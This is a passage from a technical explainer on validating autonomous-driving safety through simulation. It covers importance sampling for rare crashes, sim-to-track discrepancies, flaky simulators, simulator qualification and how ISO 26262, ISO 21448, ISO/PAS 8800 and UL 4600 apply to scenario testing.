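for rare failures. Since Nμ is the expected number of failures, a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If one run in 100,000 fails, that means ten million runs. At five minutes each, they take 50 million minutes, or about 95 years. A thousand computers could finish in five weeks, but would have to start again with every new version of the software.

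*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) counts collisions in a very simple simulator, where a car with faulty measurements crosses an intersection as another vehicle approaches. For vehicles coming from the south, it took 707 million runs to collect 1,028 collisions, a rate of 1.45 per million. The counts for all four directions took three weeks on a dedicated computer cluster. If each run had taken five minutes, the count for the southern direction alone would have required 6,700 years of computing time.

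They needed these collisions as a reference for a diffusion model that generates harmful measurement errors for any starting positions and speeds. Training it for the southern direction took 16 hours on one graphics card. Such a model produces examples of failures but does not estimate how likely they are.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let I(x) be 1 if the disturbances x lead to a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the sum of p(x) over all failures. Multiplying and dividing by another distribution q, the proposal, doesn't change it:

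μ = Σ I(x) p(x) = Σ q(x) · I(x) p(x)/q(x)

The right-hand side is the average of I(x) p(x)/q(x) when x comes from q. The tester therefore draws N disturbances from q and calculates

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a distribution q, in which failures are more common than in p, the distribution expected in real driving. To estimate the real failure rate, it weights each failure by p/q, the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. The estimate is correct on average provided that q can produce every failure that p can.

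Take the earlier detector that misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, independently each time, and suppose that the car crashes if it misses her in ten given frames in a row. The true probability is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now let the simulated detector miss her in 90% of frames:

- share of runs that crash: 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349
- weight of each crash: (0.1/0.9)¹⁰ = 2.87 × 10⁻¹⁰
- estimate: 0.349 × 2.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰

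About 200 runs give a relative error of 10%, whereas plain sampling needs a trillion. The ideal proposal distribution would draw only failures, in proportion to their true probability, so every run would have the weight μ, the overall probability of failure. But constructing it requires knowing μ, so practical methods approximate it step by step.

### Making detection fail where it matters

In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) combined importance sampling with a perception error model. They fitted the model to the output of YOLOv3, an image-based object detector, on 37,498 labelled obstacles in KITTI, a public collection of real traffic images. The model uses an obstacle's type, position, rotation and visibility to predict the probability that the detector will find it.

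In the test, run in CARLA, two cars drive at 70 km/h, 15 m apart. The car in front brakes at the end of the road, and the one behind applies its emergency brakes if it detects an obstacle within 10 m. A gap of less than 2 m counts as a crash. Each run has 100 steps of 0.05 s. The only random element is whether the detector finds the car ahead at each step.

The proposal q is a small neural network that sets the detection probability according to the distance between the cars. Training takes place in stages because the first runs contain no crashes to learn from:

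1. Simulate 100 runs with the current proposal.
2. Select the least safe ones, at most 5%.
3. Adjust the proposal to make such runs more likely, giving more weight to those that are probable under the real error model.
4. Repeat with the new proposal, ten times in all.

The estimate then comes from another 100 runs. Because each run's weight is the product of 100 ratios, the weights can differ so much that a few runs dominate the training. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.1 during training, but not in the final estimate.

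The trained proposal barely changed the probability of detecting the car ahead while the cars were far apart, keeping it at 98% to 99.9%, and lowered it as they came close enough for a missed detection to matter. The table compares it with plain sampling and with a naive proposal that sets this probability to 50% at every distance. The estimates are averages over ten repetitions.

| Sampling method | Runs for the estimate | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
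|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Naive | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Naive | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adapted to distance | 100, after 1,000 for training | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The naive proposal caused more crashes than the trained one, but its crashes involved many unnecessary misses and were about 10⁶⁹ times less probable. Its estimate is too low by a factor of more than 10³³.

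The trained proposal's estimate is rough. Its standard error is 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, three quarters of the estimate, and other ways of ranking the runs during training gave values from 2.0 to 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Checking the estimate by plain sampling would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ runs.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) tests a similar method on problems where the answer could still be checked. In one, a crosswalk scenario with random pedestrian movements and measurement errors, ten million plain runs gave a failure probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵. Each method was then given 50,000 runs, in which plain sampling would find about three failures on average. Over ten trials, plain sampling was off by an average of 28%. Importance sampling was off by 22%, nearly always on the low side, when its proposal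 distribution ignored the state of the scene, and by 9% when the distribution depended on it.

### Confident underestimates

An estimate can have a small standard error and still be wrong. In the braking experiment, the naive proposal's estimate after 100 runs had a standard error of only 18%, but after 1,000 runs the estimate was 18,000 times as high. The 100 runs had included none of the kind that contribute most to the true probability, so the standard error did not reflect them.

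A proposal can also miss a whole type of failure. Suppose that the error in the measured distance to the vehicle ahead has a standard deviation of 1 m. The car hits that vehicle if it appears at least 4 m too far away, and brakes so hard that it is hit from behind if the vehicle appears at least 3 m too near. The second error is much more common:

| Failure | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least 4 m too far | 0.00003 |
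| At least 3 m too near | 0.00135 |
| Either | 0.00138 |

If a search finds only the first kind of failure and the tester draws errors around +4 m, about half of the runs crash and the estimate quickly settles at 0.00003, which is too low by a factor of 44. An error of −3 m is seven standard deviations from the centre of this proposal distribution, so it would occur about once in a trillion runs.

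Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that sampling can underestimate the probability of failure even when the reported error is small. In an example with two failure regions, a proposal distribution that covered only one of them gave an estimate about 50% too low, with a reported relative error below 5%. To avoid this, they learn the shape of the failure region from a first set of runs, extend it to include every point not yet known to be safe, and sample around the most likely point of each part. This gives an upper limit on the probability.

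That guarantee assumes that anything more extreme than a failure is also a failure. The pedestrian in the earlier example, who steps out after 2.5 s, is a counterexample, because detecting her late was worse than never detecting her. So it makes sense to search broadly for different kinds of failure before estimating their probability, though no search can guarantee finding them all.

### Recent methods for rare events

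According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), importance sampling or splitting is essential when the simulation runs the actual driving software, because millions of plain runs take too long even on a large computer cluster. Splitting, also known as subset simulation, replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones. For example, the tester first estimates how often the gap falls below 10 m, then how often it goes on to fall below 6 m in those runs, and so on down to zero. If each of five levels has a probability of 0.1, the probability of the gap reaching zero is their product, one in 100,000, and no level needs millions of runs.

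The method gets enough runs at each level by making small changes to runs that reached the previous level. Innes and Ramamoorthy consider this too slow for simulators that take a long time to run, and in an example from Arief and colleagues, splitting gave an estimate that was 30% to 40% too low. Even so, engineers consulted for *From Research to Practice* said they already used similar techniques, and that the main difficulty was scenarios with many parameters.

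*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) addresses this difficulty and the problem of missed failure regions by adapting a mixture of several proposals. In its numerical examples, the method accurately estimated probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000, and its advantage over older methods grew with the number of dimensions. The examples were general reliability problems, not driving simulations. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a guarantee on how far an estimate from a limited number of runs is likely to be from the true probability.

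### When the error model is wrong

All these methods estimate how often the car would fail if perception erred exactly as p describes. More runs don't correct a mistake in p, and even a small mistake can greatly distort the estimated probability of a rare failure. If a crash takes seven independent misses in a row and the detector misses 2% of frames instead of the 1% that p assumes, the crash is 2⁷ = 128 times as probable as estimated.

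Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their result depends on a correctly calibrated error model, and that their model leaves out weather and time of day. The model also treats errors at successive steps as independent once the obstacle's position and type are known. Their estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is close to the probability of seven independent misses at 1% each, which is 10⁻¹⁴. If each miss were followed by another with probability 0.9, the probability of seven in a row would be 0.01 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.005, or about one in 190.

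*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* corrects for both the uncertainty from limited data and the error from dividing distance into steps. A model with such steps treats obstacles at the near and far ends of a step alike, although the detector may perform differently on them. Allowing for both sources of error produced cautious safety estimates in tests where simpler models did not.

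Importance sampling at least lets the tester check how much the estimate depends on the error model without running the simulator again, because changing p changes only the weights of the simulated crashes. This works as long as the control software stays the same and the proposal covers the errors that the new model makes likely. In the example with ten missed frames, the same 200 runs also give the earlier figure of one in 26 for misses that tend to follow one another. After retraining the network, engineers can recalculate the weights using its new error statistics.

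## Whether failures found in simulation also happen on the road

A simulated crash may never occur on a road because the model of perception errors is wrong or because the simulator is inaccurate. The simulator only approximates camera images, brakes and pedestrians. A search that tries thousands of scenarios can find crashes caused by poor approximations instead of by faults in the driving software.

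### Where a simulator can be wrong

Rendered images lack some effects of a real lens, such as stray reflections and motion blur, so a network trained on real photographs may do better or worse on them. Simulated lidar also differs from real lidar. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives thinner point clouds as a possible reason why the simulated car drove differently from the real one.

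Other mismatches have nothing to do with sensors. The simulated car may brake or turn differently from the real car. Simulated pedestrians often follow a fixed path, whereas a real one may stop or run when she notices the car. The driving software may also run more slowly on the car's computer than on the one used for testing, so its commands come later. How much each mismatch matters depends on how the test represents perception:

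| Mismatch | Real network on simulated data | Perception error model | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered images | changes what the network detects | no direct effect | no effect |
| Sensor physics | changes what the network detects | no direct effect | no effect |
| Vehicle dynamics | changes the outcome | changes the outcome | changes the outcome |
| Behaviour of other road users | changes the outcome and the images | changes the outcome and the errors drawn | changes the outcome |
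| Timing | wrong if the test computer is faster or slower than the car's | the model has to include perception's delay | the tester has to set the delay |

End-to-end systems belong in the first column because they need images to drive. An error model avoids the first two mismatches because its statistics come from real sensor data.

Even when testers choose the perception errors themselves, the result depends on how accurately the simulator models braking. Suppose the car in the stopping example brakes at 7 m/s² in the simulator but only 6 m/s² on the road. At 15 m/s, its stopping distance grows from 20.6 to 23.3 m. If the pedestrian first becomes visible at 30 m, the longest detection lapse that avoids a crash falls from 0.63 to 0.45 s. A half-second lapse would therefore be safe in the simulator but cause a crash on the road.

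### From simulation to a test track

Fremont and colleagues checked simulated results with a real car. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and walks on. They described it in Scenic, a programming language for defining probability distributions over traffic scenes. The program draws three values at random: the delay before the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 s), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 s).

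VerifAI, an open-source toolkit, drew values from this program, ran each case in the LGSVL simulator and calculated its robustness value. The centres of the car and the pedestrian always had to stay more than 2.5 m apart, and the car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre. The simulated streets were a detailed copy, made from lidar scans and photographs, of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. Apollo 3.5 drove both the simulated and the real car.

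Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% violated the requirement. The researchers chose seven cases to test on the track: two failures (F), three safe cases close to failures in the parameter space (M, for marginal) and two surrounded by other safe cases (S). They avoided a group of failures with long starting delays, which the track equipment could not easily reproduce.

A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The platform could not start automatically when the car reached a given point, so a person started it at the end of a countdown. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day to do about 25 runs.

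| Case | Minimum distance in simulation | Runs on the track | Minimum distance on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 |

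Cases that failed in simulation were also unsafe in five of eight track runs (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy. Cases that were safe in simulation were also safe in 14 of 15 track runs (93.3%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (31% to 86% for the failures and 70% to 99% for the safe cases), even if we treat repeated runs of the same case as independent.

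The simulation was clearly somewhat predictive of the track results, since five of eight is far more than one of 15. Some failures did not recur, which is less surprising given that F1 and F2 violated the requirement by only 0.27 and 0.59 m, while the distances in F1's four track runs differed by up to 4 m. Failures this close to the limit are the hardest to reproduce, and Sim-ATAV targeted them in 2018 by searching for robustness values near zero.

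M3 had a larger simulated distance than S1, yet M3 was the case that was safe in simulation but failed on the track. It differed in having failures nearby in the parameter space. The results of neighbouring cases may therefore predict a case's behaviour on the track better than its own robustness value does, although one failed run can't establish this.

The simulator could miss more failures than it finds, because nearly all cases are safe in simulation. If one in 15 of those roughly 1,270 safe cases were unsafe on the track, the simulator would have missed about 85 failures. By comparison, about 16 of the 26 simulated failures would also be unsafe on the track. The number of missed failures is probably much lower than 85, because the car stayed more than 7 m from the dummy in nine of the 15 track runs, and the one failure came from a case chosen because it lay near simulated failures.

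Fremont and colleagues replayed the track data to find likely causes for the six unsafe runs. They attributed four to planning, because Apollo alternated between yielding and overtaking, and one to prediction. They attributed the sixth, the collision, to perception, which lost track of the dummy for at least a second. The two unsafe runs of F1 had different causes, so they can't both have failed for the same reason as the simulated car. A matching outcome on the track therefore does not show that the simulator reproduced the fault.

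To separate errors in the simulator from errors in running the test, the researchers measured when and how the dummy moved in four track runs, then used these measurements to simulate each run five times. The largest deviation between the simulated and real car's paths ranged from 5 to 11 on a scale that combines metres and seconds, compared with only 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not correctly model a slight uphill slope.

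### The same scenario in two simulators

Track tests are expensive, so a cheaper check is to repeat a scenario in another simulator. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) did this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* with two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested PeVi, which warns the driver about pedestrians but does not brake. A genetic algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed on a plain, straight road.

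The search produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, all of them collisions or near misses. The researchers called a scenario unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other:

| Result in the other simulator | 229 unsafe scenarios from PreScan | 236 unsafe scenarios from Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Still unsafe | 78 (34.1%) | 212 (89.8%) |
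| Still a collision or near miss, but PeVi detected the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |
| No longer a collision or near miss | 106 | 24 |

In most of the disagreements, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close. Differences in how the simulators move objects therefore mattered more than differences in what PeVi detected, even though the study was of a detection system. Detection was also inconsistent. In another 38 PreScan scenarios, PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed her in Pro-SiVIC. Among the 275 PreScan scenarios that remained dangerous in Pro-SiVIC, the detection result changed in 83, or 30%.

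The agreement rate depends heavily on which simulator the search used. A search optimises its scenarios for one simulator, so it may find failures that depend on that simulator's quirks, and this seems to have happened more with PreScan. Because the scenarios were selected for danger, the figures are weak evidence of how often the two simulators would agree on ordinary traffic.

The apparent causes of PeVi's failures also differed between the simulators. In both, PeVi missed the pedestrian in every generated scenario with a car speed of at least 72 km/h. But an engineer who used only Pro-SiVIC would have concluded that the pedestrian's direction and speed mattered most, while one who used only PreScan would have concluded that the car's speed did.

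Some of the differences were visible, such as the pedestrians' clothes and movements. PreScan's pedestrian was a man who swung his arms, and Pro-SiVIC's was a woman who pumped hers like a sprinter. Others were in the software. PeVi received Pro-SiVIC's data as a stream of messages and lost about one in five because it could not process them fast enough. Borg and colleagues ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result, which they found removed the effect of the lost messages.

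Results are also easier to compare between simulators when the score doesn't depend on the simulated sensor. When the researchers moved Pro-SiVIC's scenarios to PreScan, the minimum time to collision changed by more than 3.5 s in 49% of them. The system recorded a value of 4 s whenever the sensor did not detect the pedestrian, so a change in detection appeared as a large change in time. The pedestrian's distance from PeVi's warning zone changed by no more than 1 m in 87% of the scenarios.

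Running tests in two simulators can also make the results more reliable. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) prioritizes failures on which two simulators agree. For a lane-keeping system, the pair predicted failures better than either simulator alone. The experiment compared these predictions with failures in a digital twin, which is itself a simulation, so it doesn't show how well the pair would predict failures of a physical car. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses the same idea to reduce inconsistent results. Agreement is weaker evidence if the simulators share a flaw, such as pedestrians who never react to the car.

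### The same scenario twice in one simulator

Even in a single simulator, a test may sometimes pass and sometimes fail although nothing has changed. Software engineers call such a test flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran randomly generated tests ten times each. The table gives the share of tests whose verdict changed.

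| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Distance to other vehicles | Keeping the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| CARLA, TransFuser (end-to-end) | 100 | 4% | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 74.4% | 66.9% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty single-lane road | 1,000 | not tested | 0.9% |

The tests in the last two rows use the same simulator and driver, so a flakiness rate applies to a particular kind of test, not to a simulator as a whole. Ten runs also miss some flaky tests, because a scenario that fails in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of passing all ten.

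*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky and discarded them. Amini and colleagues advise against discarding flaky tests. They watched videos of 40 flaky tests in CARLA and found only one that broke the laws of physics, when the street disappeared beneath the car. In 11, the car or other vehicles became unstable, for example spinning around. The other 28 showed ordinary driving with small differences, such as a traffic light changing slightly earlier, and some of these may reveal real weaknesses.

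Repeating each test exposes more failures but takes more simulations. When 1,000 Pylot tests ran ten times each, 66 violated the distance requirement at least once, compared with 19 of 1,000 tests that ran once each. At the single-run rate, 10,000 different tests would have produced about 190 failures with the same number of simulations. Repetition is more useful for measuring how often a known scenario fails than for finding new failures.

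The paper's most extreme comparison is hard to believe. For CARLA's built-in driver, the paper reports that 645 tests had a distance violation when each test ran ten times, but none did when each ran once. If 645 tests failed at least once in 10,000 runs, about 65 of the 1,000 single runs should have failed.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin tested a newer end-to-end system, TransFuser++, on 220 CARLA scenarios. Over ten runs, the number of violations changed in 96 of them (43.6%). A scenario counted as inconsistent even if it failed every run, for example if the car crashed once in one run and twice in another. Results varied most for the requirements to keep up with traffic and avoid other vehicles, and much less for collisions with pedestrians. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a simpler driver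 and no pedestrians, only three of 1,000 scenarios were flaky.

Osikowicz and colleagues also compared the sensor data and commands step by step. In CARLA, the runs' similarity fell below 10% within 12 seconds. Small differences can produce such a low figure because the measure multiplies the similarities of all observations and commands up to that point. At 20 steps a second, 12 seconds contain 480 observations and commands, so an average similarity of 99.5% gives a product of about 9%.

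In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, repeated runs began to differ within the first three observations, so most of the variation seems to come from how the simulator sets up a scenario. A tiny difference can grow enough to change the outcome. In one scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes cut in ahead of the ego vehicle and caused a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind it and caused a milder one. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several possible causes, including physics calculations, image rendering and concurrent tasks. Rounding errors and software that schedules events by the computer's clock instead of simulated time can also contribute.

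Real tests vary too, as the 11 m spread in M2's track runs shows, but a simulator's accidental variation doesn't necessarily resemble variation on the road. If a scenario fails in three of ten simulations because of processor scheduling, this suggests that the scenario lies near a hazard boundary, but not that the real car would fail three times in ten.

### Simulators built from recorded drives

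One way to make simulated images more realistic is to reconstruct a real street from recorded sensor data. A neural radiance field is a neural network that gives the colour and opacity of every point in a scene. Gaussian splatting describes the scene with a large number of coloured, partly transparent blobs instead. Both calculate the colour of a pixel by adding up what lies along its line of sight:

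C = Σ cᵢ αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

where cᵢ is the colour of the i-th point or blob, counted from the camera, and αᵢ its opacity. The product gives the share of light that passes everything in front of it. Training adjusts the colours and opacities until the calculated images match the recorded ones. The simulator can then calculate what a camera would record from a new position.

This reduces the first mismatch in the table, since the textures, buildings and light come from a real street. It does not make the simulated brakes more realistic, and it introduces errors when the car leaves the recorded path. Training rewards images that look right from that path, even if the underlying geometry is wrong. If the model places a parked car 25 m away instead of 20 m and makes it correspondingly larger, the image from the recorded position is the same. But if the simulated car moves 2 m to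 the left, the parked car should shift by 40 pixels in an image 800 pixels wide with a 90° field of view, and it shifts by only 32. Lidar data and images from other points along the path limit such errors but may not remove them.

In safety tests, the ego vehicle is especially likely to leave the recorded path because it may have to swerve. Braking is easier to simulate, since the camera stays on the path and only reaches each point later. Other road users are harder to simulate. If they repeat their recorded movements, a car behind the ego vehicle will drive into it when the ego vehicle brakes unexpectedly. If a separate program controls them, its mistakes affect the test.

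Recorded drives also contain few near-collisions, so testers have to add hazards to the recordings, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. The background remains realistic, but the added pedestrian may have the wrong shadow or a blurred outline, and these flaws may cause a network to detect or miss them.

Generative world models are neural networks that learn from many drives, rather than a single recording, to predict the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's commands. They can therefore generate snow, a different street or a pedestrian, and continue the scene wherever the car goes. But each new image builds on earlier generated ones, so errors can accumulate. If an object has a 1% chance of disappearing or changing its shape at each step of 0.1 s, the chance of this happening within ten seconds is 63%.

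Errors made by the scene generator are a particular problem for tests of perception. If a pedestrian vanishes from the perception system's object list for half a second, either the network missed her or the generator failed to draw her. A conventional simulator stores her true position, so testers can tell which happened and rerun the test with perfect perception. A generator that produces only images doesn't record where she should be. A generator that works from a list of objects does, but testers still have to check that each image matches the list. The frequency of an event in generated scenes also doesn't show how often it happens on the road, so testers need further evidence before using that frequency as the probability p in importance sampling.

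### Qualifying a simulator

Developers have long compared their simulators with physical tests, in different ways. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how Volvo Cars adjusts a simulation until the car's set speed and the other vehicle's path match those from the track, then measures the remaining differences. This makes the comparison fair, but it tests whether the simulator can reproduce a known run, which is easier than predicting a new one. *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (Saraswat, Vishe and Singh, 2026) proposes thresholds for how closely simulated and physical results must agree before simulation can replace physical tests of selected driver assistance features.

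An international scheme now exists. On 7 October 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which sets out criteria and procedures for assessing virtual test environments in open-loop and closed-loop tests. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that it can support the evidence manufacturers submit under UN Regulation No. 185, and that it qualifies an environment at three levels:

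- the performance of the simulation environment
- the process by which its developers built it
- the way testers use it

Comparisons with track tests address the performance level. *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification* (Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues, 2022) develops a qualification procedure and checks its method of comparison against physical tests at Transport Canada's track. Anctil and Khastgir later led the work on the ISO document. *A Comprehensive Approach for the Validation of Virtual Testing Toolchains* (2021), from IAMTS, an alliance of testing organisations, also proposes a four-step comparison with physical tests.

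The other two levels matter because agreement in a few comparisons can be luck or apply only to those conditions. A simulator that lost a fifth of its messages, as in the PeVi tests, could still match a track run that changed slowly. And a simulator that is accurate for braking on a dry road may be useless for testing cameras in snow. Anctil and colleagues therefore tied their comparison to the operational design domain and the purpose of the test. Assessment also has to continue after the first round. In the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, a supplier recommends defining requirements for the simulator alongside those for the vehicle, and continuously collecting new data from test drives.

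The ISO (2026) document does not cover the validation of individual models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics, or the performance of the driving system. Testers who run a real perception network on simulated images therefore need separate evidence that the camera model is accurate enough for that network. They may need new evidence after retraining, because the new network may be affected by image flaws that did not affect the old one.

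Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving software developer that contributed to the document, told Highways News that the company hopes the document will develop further "to cover the latest advances in simulation methods". Generative simulators would be difficult to cover because each retraining can change how they render every street and pedestrian, so an assessment of one version may not hold for the next.

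## What safety standards and regulations ask of scenario testing

A manufacturer with a credible simulator still has to decide which scenarios to run and which results count as safe. Four industry standards guide these decisions and, though voluntary, are used by regulators. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, requires assessors to be competent in two of them, ISO 26262 and an early version of ISO 21448.

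### Four standards for one missed pedestrian

Take the car that hits a pedestrian because perception fails to list her for one second. The standard that applies depends on the cause of the lapse:

| Cause | Standard |
|---|---|
| A loose cable interrupted the camera's signal | ISO 26262, on malfunctions |
| The camera and computer worked, but the network does not recognise dark clothes at dusk | ISO 21448, on insufficient abilities |
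| The training data contained hardly any pedestrians at dusk, and nobody checked | ISO/PAS 8800, on AI components in road vehicles |
| The company argued that the car was safe because it would never drive at dusk, but it does | UL 4600, on the safety case |

The last three causes can all contribute to the same crash.

When dark clothes at dusk cause the lapse, nothing has malfunctioned. The camera delivers a correct image, the computer runs the network as its developers trained it, and the planner responds properly to an object list that lacks the pedestrian. Replacing every part would not prevent the crash. The same was largely true in Tempe, where the software discarded the woman's past positions because its designers had written it to do so.

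EU law also distinguishes functional safety from operational safety. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. Operational safety covers hazards "without system faults", and the regulation's first example is a false or missed detection. ISO 21448 calls operational safety the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

Error injection is useful for both kinds of hazard. If a tester deletes the pedestrian from the object list for one second, the planner reacts the same way whether the test represents a loose cable or a weak network. But the two causes need different evidence of how often the lapse occurs. For random hardware failures, ISO 26262 suggests numerical limits, such as less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours for the most critical functions. A network has no comparable failure rate of its own, because the frequency of its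 errors depends on how often the car drives at dusk and who is on the road.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers how developers specify, train and test AI components. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) reports that the specification calls for synthetic edge cases to expose gaps in the training data and the model, but leaves developers to choose how to generate them.

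UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. The standard lists topics the argument must address, including machine learning and the operational design domain, and calls for an independent assessment. It does not set pass marks for driving tests.

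### How ISO 21448 sorts scenarios

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. It numbers the four resulting areas:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: change the system, then test it again | Area 1: keep it that way |
| Unknown | Area 3: search for these scenarios | Area 4: no action needed |

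Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. When a search finds a new failure, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and a successful repair moves it to area 1.

A triggering condition is a condition in a scenario that exposes a weakness of the system and so causes a hazardous reaction. For example, a search that runs the real perception network might find a crash in which a car travels at 15 m/s at dusk and a pedestrian in dark clothes becomes visible 30 m ahead. The network takes one second to detect her, and the car hits her at 8.8 m/s. The weakness is slow detection, and the triggering condition is dark clothes at dusk. The 30 m distance determines whether the delay causes harm, but it is not a weakness of the network.

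A test with chosen errors supplies only part of this, because it shows which lapse the planner cannot tolerate but not what could cause it. To complete the entry, engineers have to run the network on simulated images or look through recordings to find a real condition that makes the network lose her for that long.

They can then reduce the risk by retraining the network, slowing the car to 10 m/s when it passes parked vans, or excluding dusk from the operational design domain. At 10 m/s, the car can tolerate a lapse of almost 2 s. If they retrain the network, testers must rerun the scenarios that the old network passed before putting them back in area 1. If they slow the car down, the network's results remain valid, but the planner needs new tests.

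### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Developers also need an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk may remain. EU law leaves this choice to the manufacturer, who must consider accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. The regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure and allows other measures.

In the earlier mileage example, perception loses a pedestrian for a second in one of every thousand close encounters, which leads to one crash per 100 million km. At an average speed of 30 km/h, that is about three crashes in ten million hours. If one in ten is fatal, this type of crash alone causes 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, or 30% of the EU's figure for all causes.

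A company can also work backwards from an allowed death rate to a maximum error rate for perception. If it allots this type of crash 1% of the total, or 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, perception may lose the pedestrian for a second in no more than about one in 30,000 encounters. This limit applies only to one car, one planner and one set of roads. If the car slows down beside parked vans, the same network can be safe with more frequent lapses.

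### Applying the clauses to a simulated robot

Hodge and colleagues tried to link generated scenarios directly to the clauses of ISO 21448. Their test system is a robot in a simulated circular room. It has to visit numbered tiles in the right order without hitting obstacles, which it senses with seven lidar beams. One language model writes room layouts, another criticises them, and a simulator runs the revised versions, all on a single laptop. If the robot does badly, the program prompts for similar layouts, and if it does well, for different ones.

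The table shows how the tasks in the standard apply to the pedestrian example and to this experiment.

| Clause | Task | Pedestrian at dusk | Robot experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Identify triggering conditions | Dark clothes at dusk | Dense obstacles near the starting point |
| 8 | Reduce the risk | Slow down beside parked vans | Further training, which the authors propose but did not carry out |
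| 9 | Plan the verification and validation | Choose speeds, distances and pass criteria | A tree of safety claims, with the evidence that each one needs |
| 10 | Test known scenarios | Rerun the crash and similar cases | 50 runs of each layout |
| 11 | Look for unknown hazardous scenarios | Search over light, clothes and sight distance | New layouts from the language models |

Each method produced 512 layouts. With two kinds of random layout, the robot completed its task in 82% and 80% of runs. It succeeded less often and hit more obstacles with the language models' layouts. The mapping also gives engineers a useful record of each failure, with the measured results, the relevant claim and a file that reproduces the layout.

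The evidence for the triggering conditions is weaker. Hodge and colleagues look for shared themes in the language model's descriptions of the worst layouts. Two descriptions mention a dense cluster of obstacles near the start. In 50 runs of the original version, the robot had 144 collisions and ran out of time twice. The model then revised the layout and described the new version as having fewer obstacles near the start and a clear initial corridor. Collisions fell to 89, but the robot ran out of time in 15 runs. The cluster may have caused the failures, but something else in the layout could have too. Removing only the cluster and rerunning the layout would have tested this. The researchers also did not keep the detailed logs that would show how the robot got stuck.

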